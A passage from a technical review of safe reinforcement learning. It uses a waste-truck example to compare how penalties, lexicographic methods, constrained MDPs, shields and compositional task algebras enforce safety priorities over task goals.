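A robot on a shelf illustrates the formula. The reward rate is −1 while the robot drives along the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and 1 while it falls off the edge, so without a penalty the robot may prefer to fall. The shelf is 1 unit long, the robot's speed is 0.2, and the fall lasts 1 unit of time. The penalty must be above 59 if τ is 0.2, above 4.4 if τ is 1, and above 5.4 if τ is 10. The threshold rises again when τ is 10 because a more patient agent gives more weight to the negative rewards on the way to the far end. If the fall takes 5 units of time and τ is 1, the threshold rises from 4.4 to 295.

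This suggests placing the penalty at the point where failure becomes inevitable. In the truck example, a designer could put it at the entrance to the one-way road, where discounting has not yet reduced it. Massiani and colleagues give the same advice for any two linked states from which failure is unavoidable, but the designer has to know where those states are.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the ordinary rewards. In a simulated satellite task with a discount factor of 0.6, failure meant crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for being at the right orbit and at rest, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite instead received 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, it could collect reward on its way to failure, so the penalty had to be 111. A third reward function, which penalized high speed and thruster use, required a penalty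 of 136.

The theorem also holds when the agent continues after a failure, as the truck does after a residential entry, but the penalty must then be larger to offset what the agent can earn afterwards. Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their results extend to noisy systems if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure regardless of the noise. If there are no such states, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at the original task and recommend limiting the risk instead.

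### When some risk is acceptable

Suppose the city allows the truck a 1 in 2,000 risk per trip of sliding into the residential zone. Crossing the icy bridge has a risk of 1 in 1,000 and saves one step, so the truck should cross on half of its trips, chosen at random. No penalty reliably produces this policy. If the penalty is below 100, the truck always crosses and takes twice the permitted risk, and if it is above 100, the truck never crosses. At 100, crossing and not crossing have the same expected return, so any share of crossings is optimal.

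Massiani and colleagues prove the point with an equally simple system in which one action is safe and the other earns a reward of 1 and then fails. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a permitted discounted risk of 0.01, the agent should choose the risky action with probability 0.1. The two actions have equal value only at a penalty of 10, where every probability of choosing the risky action is equally good. This critical penalty stays at 10 for any other positive permitted risk, so it does not reflect how much risk the designer allows.

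A large enough penalty can therefore enforce "as little risk as possible", but not a limit such as "at most 1 in 2,000". A constrained MDP includes such a limit as a constraint separate from the reward. If the truck must take no avoidable risk, a filter that blocks unsafe actions makes the size of the penalty irrelevant. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2026) shows this by separating safety from reward entirely.

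## Enforcing priority without a single reward

The penalties in the last two sections combine safety and the task into a single reward. A designer can instead keep them separate and rank them by other means. The case for a single reward is that standard learning algorithms require one, and a large enough penalty often produces the right ranking. But the right penalty depends on the environment, which the designer may not know, and a weighted sum cannot, in general, represent a strict ranking.

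### How far the arguments hold

Standard algorithms rely on a single reward. They estimate the value of a state from the reward for the next move plus the value of the state it leads to, which works because rewards add up. A weighted sum of several rewards adds up in the same way. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main benefit of weighting, although they develop an alternative.

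For any finite problem, a large enough penalty makes the best policy follow the ranking, but an agent trained with a huge penalty may never find that policy.

The objection about the unknown environment is sound, as the icy bridge example showed. The alternatives also need information, such as a tolerance, a cost limit or a model of the environment. But the designer can take a cost limit from the requirement itself instead of working it out from the map.

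Since sufficient penalties exist in finite problems, the objection about weighted sums is weaker for strict rankings than it sounds. It is much stronger when the designer tolerates some violations. Suppose the dispatcher accepts one residential entry per trip, but no more, and otherwise wants the shortest route:

| Route | Residential entries | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

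The dispatcher wants Route B. If each entry carries a penalty equal to p steps, B scores better than A only if p is below 5 and better than C only if p is above 15, so no value of p makes B the best route.

### Which changes to an agent's values enforce priority

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, gives an exact condition for when safety takes priority. The paper responds to AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In the paper, the agent uses its own reward to assign each action a value. A function then transforms these values, possibly differently for permitted and forbidden actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest result.

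The agent always takes a permitted action if and only if every possible transformed value of any forbidden action is lower than every possible transformed value of the best permitted action. The table applies this condition to four transformations, assuming that own values can vary independently.

| Transformation | Does it enforce priority? |
|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed penalty c from forbidden actions | Only if own values lie between −M and M, and c > 2M |
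| Multiply the values of forbidden actions by a fixed positive factor | No |
| Squeeze forbidden values into the range 0 to 1 and permitted values into the range 1 to 2 | Yes |
| Set forbidden values to minus infinity (a veto) | Yes |

For example, if the truck's own values lie between −5 and 5, the penalty must be above 10, because at exactly 10 a forbidden action worth 5 ties with a permitted action worth −5. If the truck's own values have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is enough. Balogh also proves that in that case the veto is the only solution that leaves the values of permitted actions unchanged.

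Squeezing works because it applies to the total value of an action. It would fail if a designer applied it to the reward for each step, because two forbidden steps worth 0.9 each would outweigh one permitted step worth 1.5. The agent therefore has to keep its own values separate from the judgement of what is permitted. The proposition takes the set of permitted actions as given, so the designer still needs a way to identify them.

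### Separate value functions, compared in order

Lexicographic reinforcement learning uses a separate value function for each criterion. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, compared the resulting lists of values in a fixed order. They considered their approach most useful for problems with several optimal solutions, where a further criterion can choose among them. For the truck under prioritized safety, the agent would select an action in three steps:

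1. Estimate how many residential entries will follow each action, and keep the actions with the fewest.
2. Among these, keep the actions that lead to the fewest other undesired labels.
3. Among these, take the action that leads to the shortest route.

Minimum violation replaces the first two steps with a single count of all undesired labels. Neither version needs weights. At the fork between Route 1 and Route 2, prioritized safety eliminates Route 1 in the first step, and minimum violation eliminates Route 2.

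*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms of this kind and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Some learn action values, and others adjust the policy directly. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the value-based algorithms treat actions within a small tolerance of the best as equal.

Choosing the tolerance also depends on the unknown environment, though less than choosing the penalties did. When outcomes are certain, any tolerance below 1 is small enough. On the icy bridge, the tolerance must be below the 0.001 difference in risk, and the estimates must be accurate to within that difference. But the tolerance does not depend on how many steps the bridge saves or compound from level to level as the penalties did.

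A more serious problem is where to rank the goal. Both semantics require the truck to deliver, so "reach the plant" should come first. Tercan and Prabhu show in a small maze that this order defeats the usual methods. The agent receives a reward at the goal and should avoid bad tiles as its second criterion:

- **With discounting,** only the fastest route has the highest value for the first criterion. The agent eliminates every detour before it considers the tiles.
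- **Without discounting,** every action that leaves the goal within reach has the same value, including waiting. Waiting touches no bad tiles, so the agent may never reach the goal.

A truck without a pure path would be in the same position, since waiting at the depot produces no labels. Preferring fewer steps does not help if that criterion ranks below the labels. One remedy is to set a time limit and record the time left in the state. Waiting then loses its value once it makes the delivery impossible, but this multiplies the number of states by the limit.

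Thresholds cause another failure. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a method that replaces each value Q with min(τ, Q), where τ is the threshold, so that all values above τ count as equal. If the threshold expressed the dispatcher's limit of one residential entry, the truck could use its allowance repeatedly, because a value function covers only future rewards. After the truck has crossed one residential zone, a route with one more entry again meets the threshold. Tercan and Prabhu attribute this finding to earlier experiments by Vamplew and colleagues, in which the method failed when rewards for the more important criterion arrived before the end of an episode.

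Tercan and Prabhu avoid both problems by comparing whole policies instead of actions. Their algorithm improves the most important criterion that has not yet reached its threshold. It calculates the policy change that would improve this criterion fastest, then adjusts that change so that it should not worsen any higher-ranked criterion. In a maze with the goal first and bad tiles second, which is the order the truck needs, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. With bad tiles first and speed second, 7 of 10 did. The algorithm can therefore solve problems that the older method cannot, but not yet reliably, even in small mazes.

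Theory has advanced faster than practice. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for several ranked rewards with a proven bound on regret, the shortfall from the best policy during learning. The result assumes that rewards and transitions have a linear form. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still listed heuristic threshold tuning among the weaknesses of existing methods.

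In principle, lexicographic learning can produce either semantics, depending on the order of the criteria. When no safe path exists, the truck delivers while entering residential zones as few times as possible if the goal ranks first, but does not deliver if avoiding those zones ranks first.

### Limits on a separate cost

A constrained MDP keeps the reward for the task and adds a cost for violations. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

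expected total cost ≤ limit.

If each entry into a residential zone has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, the truck may never enter one. Ordinary penalties for all other labels then produce prioritized safety, as long as a safe path exists. A higher limit produces neither semantics, because the truck will enter residential zones, up to the limit, whenever an entry saves enough steps. Minimum violation needs no separate cost because it counts all labels alike.

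When every route to the plant enters a residential zone, a limit of 0 makes the truck refuse to go there, however large the goal reward is. The reward still determines what the truck does instead. With the penalties from the roadworks example, it would again leave its waste in the commercial zone. If even refusing risks a violation, as when a car is moving too fast to stop, no policy meets the limit, so the problem has no solution.

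A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn it back into a problem with a single reward. The algorithm subtracts λ × cost from the reward, raises the multiplier λ while the cost is above the limit, and lowers it while the cost is below. The algorithm therefore searches for the right penalty during training. With a limit of 0, λ can never fall, because the cost is never negative.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit. An important difference is whether the limit applies on average or to every run. If the dispatcher's limit of one entry applies on average, the best policy splits its trips evenly between Routes A and C. It averages one entry and 20 steps, which is shorter than Route B, but half of the trips enter two residential zones. If the limit applies to every run, the truck takes Route B.

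One way to enforce a limit on every run is to record the remaining allowance in the state. After the truck's first residential entry, its remaining allowance is 0, so a second entry would break the limit. Recording the allowance also fixes the problem with thresholds, where the allowance kept renewing.

A limit can also apply to the probability of at least one violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability is never higher than the expected number of violations, so putting the same limit on the expected number is more cautious, and may be too cautious. In the earlier example with two roads, a limit of 0.6 on the probability allows the road with a 50% chance of three entries, while the same limit on the expected number allows neither road.

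A designer can also treat a ranked list of requirements as a series of constrained problems. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the requirements one at a time, from the most important down, until no policy can meet them all. Suppose the first requirement is to make the delivery and the second is to stay out of residential areas. If every delivery route crosses a residential area, no policy can meet both. The designer can then minimize the number of residential entries among the policies that deliver.

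### LexiSafe

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, combine a ranking with cost limits for agents that learn only from recorded runs. Such offline training avoids accidents during learning, but the agent can't try out actions that are missing from the data. The version with one cost has three parts:

1. It estimates from the recordings how much future cost and reward each action leads to.
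2. In the cost phase, it makes recorded actions more likely if they lead to less cost than usual in their state.
3. In the reward phase, it favours actions that lead to more reward, minus λ times their cost. The multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

Another version of LexiSafe ranks several costs by importance and gives each its own limit and its own phase before the reward phase. The order of the phases partly enforces the ranking, but the reward phase still uses a weighted sum. The ranking is also less strict than a true lexicographic order, because LexiSafe accepts any cost up to its limit in exchange for reward.

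For the truck, the first cost would be residential entries, the second would be other labels, and the reward would be delivery. With both limits at 0, the truck would not deliver whenever no pure path exists. It would follow prioritized safety only if the designer raised the second limit just enough to allow the best safe route, and the designer would need to know the map to do that.

Yang and colleagues prove that after the cost phase, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an error that shrinks as the data grow. A similar bound applies to the reward lost in the reward phase. To make both errors smaller than ε, the number of recorded steps must grow in proportion to

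T⁴ / ε², where T = 1/(1 − γ).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, T is 200 and T⁴ is 1.6 billion, so the formula is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows than for deciding how much data to collect. The proofs also assume that the recordings cover everything the learned policy might do.

The guarantee also does not bound the cost of the final policy. It applies to the policy after the cost phase, but the agent that people would use has also gone through the reward phase. Yang and colleagues assume that this later training preserves safety, and rely on λ to keep the policy safe.

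They tested the single-cost version on twelve tasks with simulated robots and vehicles, five from Safety Gymnasium and seven from Bullet Safety Gym. Costs in the table are fractions of the limit, so an agent is safe on a task if its average cost is below 1. Each pair lists the Safety Gymnasium average first.

| Method | Safe tasks | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
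| LSPC-O, with separate models for safety and performance | 12 of 12 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.23 |
| FISOR, with hard constraints | 12 of 12 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| BC-Safe, which imitates safe recordings | 9 of 12 | 0.70 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.83 |

The average costs for BC-Safe are calculated from its results on the individual tasks. The averages printed in the paper, 0.14 and 0.94, do not match those results. Of two other methods, one was safe on only seven tasks and the other on only four.

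LexiSafe earned the most reward of the methods that were always safe, though only slightly more than LSPC-O. Its cost was higher than FISOR's on all twelve tasks, so a strict ranking that put the lowest cost first would have favored FISOR on every one. The benchmark therefore supports using LexiSafe to earn reward within a cost limit rather than to minimize violations.

Another experiment used recorded runs from the driving simulator MetaDrive, with separate costs for crashes and speeding. Whichever cost ranked higher, LexiSafe brought it below its limit first, then the other cost, and then increased the reward. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 for crashes. None of the four crash weights produced a satisfactory policy.

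This is evidence that a large penalty can fail in practice, but it does not show that every weighted sum would fail. The training method weights recorded actions by an exponential function of their estimated advantage. Multiplying a cost by 5,000 can therefore distort training unless the designer rescales that function, and the paper does not report doing so. The comparison also left the weight for speeding unchanged.

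### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them, which amounts to the veto in Balogh's proposition. To find out which actions to block, it needs a model of the possible results of each action. For the truck, the calculation would run as follows:

1. Start with all states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might enter a residential zone or lead to a state already removed.
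3. Repeat until no more states drop out.
4. Allow only actions that cannot enter a residential zone or lead to a removed state.

Suppose a one-way road leads to a residential zone and the truck can't stop on it. The calculation first removes the last cell before the zone, then the one before that, and so on back to the junction. The shield therefore blocks the turn onto the road. Discounting doesn't affect this decision, whereas in the earlier example it reduced the distant penalty to almost nothing.

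Balogh shows why a shield has to look ahead. In one simulated world, the agent must bring water to a thirsty person within two steps, but the only water is poisoned. The agent should replace the water right away, because doing something else first causes no immediate harm but leaves only harmful choices on the next step. Agents that judged only immediate consequences caused avoidable harm, while agents with a look-ahead shield caused none in 486 episodes. The test worlds were small, and the agents had a correct model of what each action could lead to.

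A shield that blocks residential entries produces prioritized safety if the reward penalizes all other labels equally. If the reward only penalizes steps, the truck takes the shortest route that avoids residential areas, which fits neither semantics. A shield alone cannot produce minimum violation, because it blocks actions and does not count violations.

When no safe path exists, the truck stays out of the residential zones and never delivers. The same happens if every road has an icy stretch near a home, because a one-in-a-million slip counts the same as a certain one in the calculation. A shield can thus prevent tiny risks that no practical penalty would, but it may also stop the agent from completing the task.

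If no action is acceptable, Balogh's agent considers only those with the lowest level of harm and chooses among them by its own values. In that world, failing to help someone is also a harm, though a lesser one than poisoning. For the truck, the designer would have to decide whether a missed delivery is worse than a residential entry, which again settles the case that prioritized safety leaves open. The level of harm is that of the worst single event, so one residential entry counts the same as three. If the truck has to deliver through residential zones, this rule alone does not make it choose the route with the fewest entries.

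### Building the ranking into the reward automatically

Other methods keep a single reward but spare the designer the choice of penalties. Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), whose journal version appeared in 2025, sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. A car on a race track, for example, must not hit the walls, should complete a lap, and should steer smoothly if possible. HPRS multiplies the scores for these classes so that the lower ones depend on the higher ones. If S, T and C are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, target and comfort, a simplified form is

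Φ = S + S × T + S × T × C.

When the safety score S is 0, progress towards the target (T) and comfort (C) add nothing. If S can only be 0 or 1, a safe state always scores higher than an unsafe one. With graded scores, a less safe state can score higher than a safer one. For example, a state with S = 0.9 and T = C = 1 scores 2.7, while one with S = 1, T = 0.2 and C = 1 scores 1.4.

At each step, HPRS adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the original reward. These additions cancel out over a run, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best. They help the agent learn faster, but the best policy's priorities must come from the original reward, which records whether the run met the task. HPRS alone produces neither semantics, because it does not count entries. It treats a safety violation as invalidating the whole run, so a truck without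 a safe path would gain nothing by delivering.

Agents trained with HPRS learned faster than agents trained with other shaped rewards on eight simulated control tasks, including driving, walking and landing a spacecraft. They also did better on a measure that respects the ranking. They benefited from comfort requirements that were compatible with safety and the target, and ignored those that conflicted with either. The method also worked on small physical race cars.

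Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate the penalties instead. They treat each norm, such as "avoid dangerous areas", as a separate objective with a reward of −1 for each violation. After a violation, the automaton that monitors the norm resets so that it can count the next one. The designer ranks the norms, and the method then works in four steps:

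1. Calculate the policies that are best for some set of positive weights.
2. Choose the one that ranks first in lexicographic order.
3. Find the smallest weights for which this policy beats all the others.
4. Train an ordinary agent with these weights as penalties.

Neufeld and colleagues use the example of a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. If the merchant only has to avoid danger, it circles near its home until time runs out. When they added a higher-ranked norm to reach the market before sunset, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second one, even though there were more resources that way.

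The calculated weights were 15.5 for the higher-ranked norm and 57.5 for the lower-ranked one, so a larger weight doesn't mean a higher rank. The weights also depend on how often and how late the agent would break each norm, and on the reward it could get by doing so. A designer who gave the more important norm the larger penalty might not get the intended ranking.

The method can produce either semantics. For prioritized safety, the designer would rank delivery first, then avoiding residential zones, then avoiding all other labelled zones as a single norm. For minimum violation, the designer would merge the last two norms into one. In both cases the truck would deliver even when no safe path exists, and under prioritized safety it would enter residential zones as few times as possible. However, the method minimizes a discounted count, so late entries still count for less than early ones.

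Each norm also has its own Q-values, so the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, for example when the truck carries no hazardous waste. The designer may then need to choose new weights for the other norms, but does not have to repeat the first step. Norms can also state what to do after a violation. In one test, the merchant had to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. It did so in the area it had to cross and still avoided the other one. A similar norm could require the truck to take the quickest way out of any residential zone it enters.

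The main obstacle is the calculation, which requires knowledge of each action's results, although the later training does not. In the worst case, the number of candidate policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. The calculation took about two and a half hours on one processor core for the merchant's two ranked norms. Neufeld and colleagues store their Q-values in tables and have not yet extended the method to neural networks.

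## Combining learned tasks under each semantics

The waste truck needs different behaviour on different trips, and training a new policy for each trip would be slow. An agent can instead learn a few basic tasks, such as "reach a trash plant", and combine them when the dispatcher sends a formula. Leahy and colleagues compare the number of policies needed for a truck that serves M pickup zones and N plants. Training one policy per destination, plus a second one per plant for avoiding residential zones, takes M + 2N policies, or 40 for 20 pickup zones and 10 plants. Combining tasks takes six policies, one for each of the five labels and one for avoiding residential zones.

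### A value for every possible target

The method builds on the Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. Ordinary Q-values are not enough to combine tasks this way, because they describe only the best target for each task. Suppose three roads lead from a junction to three plants, labelled {T, Rec}, {T, H} and {H}. If the {T, H} plant is the farthest away, the Q-values for T describe the road to the {T, Rec} plant and those for H describe the road to the {H} plant. Neither set describes the road to the {T, H} plant, which is the only one that satisfies T ∧ H.

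The agent therefore learns an extended Q-value function, which gives the value of each action in each state for each possible target. It then combines the values for each target and action:

- **Or:** take the maximum of the two tasks' values.
- **And:** take the minimum.
- **Not:** add the values from the best-case and worst-case tasks, then subtract the task's own value.

The best-case task gives every target the higher final reward, and the worst-case task gives every target the lower one. The table uses the rewards from the paper's grid experiments, which are −0.1 per step and a final reward of 2 or −0.1. Each entry is the value of setting off towards that plant.

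| Plant | Steps | T | H | T ∨ H | T ∧ H | ¬H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, Rec} | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| {T, H} | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| {H} | 2 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

For the first plant, the value of ¬H is 1.7 + (−0.4) − (−0.4) = 1.7. For each task, the truck goes to the plant with the highest value in that task's column, which is {T, H} for T ∧ H and {H} for T ∨ H.

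Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that these combinations equal the values the agent would learn by training on the combined task, assuming that actions are deterministic and the tasks differ only in their final rewards. With K basic tasks, an agent can solve up to 2^(2^K) combined tasks, or 16 when K is 2. In a grid with 40 goals, seven basic tasks were enough, while an earlier method that supported only "or" needed 40. Each extended function takes longer to learn than an ordinary one, so the method reduces total training time only when the agent has several tasks to solve.

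### Why "not" is free only under minimum violation

Under minimum violation, the penalties along the way are the same for every basic task, so the value of heading for a target is still a path total P plus a final reward F. If G is the goal reward and B the penalty for bad termination, the formula for "not" gives

(P + G) + (P + B) − (P + F) = P + (G + B − F).

Negation leaves the path total P unchanged and swaps the two final rewards. This is Theorem 5 of Leahy and colleagues. On Route 1, with η = 20 and a goal reward of 2, P is −2.5. The plant is a wrong target for the task R, so its value under R is −2.5 − 40 = −42.5. The negation formula gives −0.5 − 42.5 + 42.5 = −0.5 for ¬R, the same value that training on ¬R would produce.

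Under prioritized safety, the penalty for crossing a residential zone is 40 in the task ¬R and 2 in the task R. Route 1 should now have a value of −38.5 and Route 2 a value of −3.2. But the formula still gives −0.5, because the agent learned R in a setting where a residential entry was no worse than any other. The stored values don't separate residential penalties from the rest of a path's total, so no arithmetic on them can recover the right answer, and the agent has to train on ¬R separately.

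It also requires every "not" to stand directly before a single label. Any Boolean formula can take this form. For instance, ¬(R ∨ C) becomes ¬R ∧ ¬C, which turns one prohibition into two.

### "Or" and "and"

Theorem 3 covers "or". A combined policy cannot loop here. The agent follows whichever stored task and target have the highest value. Every step has a negative reward, so the value of the rest of that route is higher after the step than before it. The maximum over all tasks and targets is at least as high, so it also rises with each step, and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

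The theorem holds for both semantics, but combining a prohibition with another task using "or" weakens the prohibition. Under T ∨ ¬R, the truck may drive through a residential zone to a trash plant, because it needs to satisfy only one side of the formula and entering the zone is an ordinary violation in task T.

Theorem 4 covers "and" when at least one target satisfies both tasks. Under minimum violation, all tasks assign the same value to a target that satisfies them all, so taking the minimum leaves that value unchanged. If a target fails one task, the minimum keeps the penalty of 40 for stopping there.

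Prioritized safety is harder because the path totals differ between tasks, but the theorem still holds with one learned prohibition. The penalties in ¬R are at least as large as those in T and H on every move, so for the {T, H} plant the minimum is always the value from ¬R. The truck therefore follows Route 2, the route it learned for ¬R.

### Two prohibitions with different routes

Suppose the dispatcher forbids both residential and commercial zones, and the agent has learned the tasks ¬R and ¬C separately. Three two-way roads, each with a one-cell zone in the middle, lead from a junction to the plant. The totals include the goal reward of 2.

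| Road | Unlabelled steps | Zone | Total in task ¬R | Total in task ¬C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 4 | residential | −38.4 | −0.4 |
| East | 4 | commercial | −0.4 | −38.4 |
| North | 10 | recycling | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Prioritized safety requires the north road, which is not the best road in either task. A Q-value measures the return when the agent acts optimally after the first step, and after a wrong turn it is usually optimal to turn back. In ¬R, a first step west therefore has a Q-value of −0.6, which is the −0.4 for the east road minus 0.2 for going out and back.

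| First step | ¬R | ¬C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| East | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| North | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

All three roads tie. Whichever one the truck takes, after one step the minimum is −0.7 for going on and −0.5 for turning back, so the truck returns to the junction and starts again, a behavior called chattering. The combined value of −0.6 is higher than the −1.0 that the truck can earn without breaking a prohibition, because it mixes the east road of one task with the west road of the other. An agent trained on ¬R ∧ ¬C as one task would assign −1.0 to the north road and −1.2 to a step east or west, and would go north.

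In the small grid described earlier, an agent with one policy for ¬C ∧ ¬D reached the goal. When Leahy and colleagues combined separately learned prohibitions instead, the agent chattered, moving back and forth between cells that have no pure path. They picked this grid by hand to cause the failure. In another grid, combinations such as A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C worked without any precaution. They conclude that simple combination often works, but did not measure how often.

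This kind of chattering cannot happen where a pure path exists, because the first step of the shortest pure path has the same value under both prohibitions, and no other step has a higher value under either.

### Two remedies and their costs

Assumption 4.1 in the 2024 paper gives two ways to restore the guarantee. One is to use only a single learned prohibition at a time. It may be a compound such as ¬R ∧ ¬C, but the agent must have trained on it. Five labels allow 31 nonempty sets of forbidden labels, so covering every possible request takes 31 policies. A designer who knows which prohibitions will come up can train far fewer, and can build any permanent prohibition into every basic task.

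The other remedy lets the dispatcher combine prohibitions freely, but requires storing several versions of each value function, each with its own set of labelled cells that the agent may cross at a lighter penalty. In the example, the versions of ¬R and ¬C that allow the recycling zone would both favour the north road, so their minimum would too.

Storing k versions makes the table take k times as much memory. Covering every set of n labelled cells takes 2^n versions, or 256 for the eight labelled cells on the paper's truck map. Leahy and colleagues suggest this remedy for maps where safe paths cross few other regions, but they use k for both the number of regions a path crosses and the number of versions stored. These numbers can differ. For example, if a path crosses at most two of the eight cells but the designer doesn't know which, there are 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 sets to store. They don't test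 the remedy in their experiments.

Chattering is possible even under Assumption 4.1 if every path enters a bad region (Remark 4.3). The argument for "and" explains why. If delivery requires two residential entries, stopping at a wrong target can have a higher value than delivering, as in the roadworks example. For a wrong target, the minimum may come from T, because of the final penalty, or from ¬R, because of the penalties on the way. It can then switch between these two tasks, which have different routes.

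### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses the direction and strength of a push has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare the minimum for each one. Leahy and colleagues compare only the actions the learned policies propose. For each target, the agent picks the action from the policy with the lower value for "and", or the higher value for "or". It then heads for the target with the best result. By their Theorem 6, this works for minimum violation.

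They also train every negated task separately here, arguing that the agent cannot compute "not" directly. With exact values, separate training should be unnecessary under minimum violation, because "not" shifts the value of all actions towards a target by the same amount and so doesn't change which action is best for that target.

The two versions of the paper differ on prioritized safety. In the main text of the 2023 version, Leahy and colleagues wrote that their formulation "does not allow for prioritized safety semantics", because the required action may not be the best one for either policy. The north road is an example, since it is not the best action for either ¬R or ¬C. But in the appendix they wrote that the two remedies extend prioritized safety to continuous actions. In 2024 they dropped the first statement and moved the second into the main text. This removed the contradiction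 but added no proof, and Theorem 6 is still stated only for minimum violation.

The extension is plausible with a single learned prohibition, but the printed rule for "and" can cause a loop when the two values tie, because it then takes the action from whichever policy comes first. Suppose the formula is T ∧ ¬R and only the west and east roads exist. At the junction, both tasks have a best value of −0.4, so the rule may follow T and send the truck west. One step later ¬R has the lower value, so the truck turns back to the junction, where the values tie again. Resolving ties in favour of the prohibition avoids this loop.

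### Two value functions instead of one per label

In the table of three plants, each row contains only two different numbers. For example, the {T, Rec} plant has a value of 1.7 if the formula accepts it and −0.4 if not. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that this always holds in deterministic settings with two possible final rewards, a pattern that Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman had noticed in 2022. The agent therefore needs only the best-case and worst-case value functions, and the basic tasks add no information. It uses the best-case value for each target that satisfies the formula and the worst-case value for every other target.

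Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared this goal-set method with the original in grids of rooms with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods reached the best possible returns, but the goal-set method reached them with less training. In a video game with image input, the original method needed less training per value function, but it had more functions to train and was slower overall. Extra basic tasks also brought no improvement in an office grid and a simulated robot task.

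They then made moves unreliable. When half of all moves in the 16-goal grid went in the wrong direction, the goal-set method's average advantage was 0.5 for formulas in which 20–40% of the terms had a "not", and 1.3 where 60–80% did. Both are large relative to the final reward of 2. They attribute this to "not" combining three imperfectly learned values and adding up their errors, whereas the goal-set method only looks values up. In the video game, where only one of five tasks contained a "not", the two methods performed about equally.

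With uncertain moves, two value functions may no longer be enough even if the agent learns them perfectly. The counterexample has one starting state and one action for every non-empty set of goals. An action leads to each goal in its set with equal probability, and costs 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. The paper prints this cost as a positive reward, but the proof subtracts it, and the result holds only with the minus sign. With two goals and a final reward of 1 for a desired goal, the returns are:

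| Action | Only goal 1 desired | Only goal 2 desired | Either goal desired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to goal 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to either at random | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Each task has a different best action. The random action is best when reaching either goal is acceptable, but an agent that learned to reach each goal separately has no reason to value it, because it misses the intended goal half the time. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 tasks, each with its own best action, so 16 goals give 65,535 tasks.

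Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof do not consider penalties for regions on the way, so we can only infer how far their result extends to the two semantics. It should apply to minimum violation in deterministic settings, because the path total is the same for every task and only the final reward varies. At the end of Route 1, the plant is worth −0.5 if the formula accepts it and −42.5 if not. The difference is always 42, so in theory a single value function and this constant would be enough.

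It does not carry over unchanged to prioritized safety, because the path total depends on what the dispatcher forbids. But each prohibition should need only one pair of functions, whatever the goal. The truck would have one pair for trips without a prohibition and another for ¬R. It would choose the pair first and then select the targets. Because it would not take a minimum over different path totals, it could not chatter. The number of possible prohibitions would remain a problem.

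Another solution is to record violations in the state. *Skill Machines*, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe it, treats this record as part of the final label. "The {T, H} plant, reached without entering R" then becomes a target like any other. All tasks can share the same penalties on the way, and one pair of functions should produce prioritized safety for any combination of prohibitions. The number of states again doubles for each label the dispatcher might forbid.

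### Planning a sequence of trips

A longer assignment might require the truck to visit a trash plant, then a recycling plant, and never a residential zone. Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy (2024), in *Comp-LTL*, plan such temporal-logic tasks with policies trained for minimum violation. Their planner has to know where each policy will take the agent, which is unclear if several regions share a label. It works as follows:

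1. Draw a graph with a node for each region and a link between neighbouring regions.
2. Mark each link with the labels whose policies might take the agent along it, judging by whether the link brings the agent closer to a region with that label.
3. Merge branches that are identical. If a label appears on several links out of a region, keep it only on the link towards the nearest such region, and delete it from all of them if they tie.
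4. Delete a label from links that leave a region with the same label, because the agent would already be at its goal and stay there.
5. Combine the graph with an automaton for the task and search for a sequence of policies that completes it.

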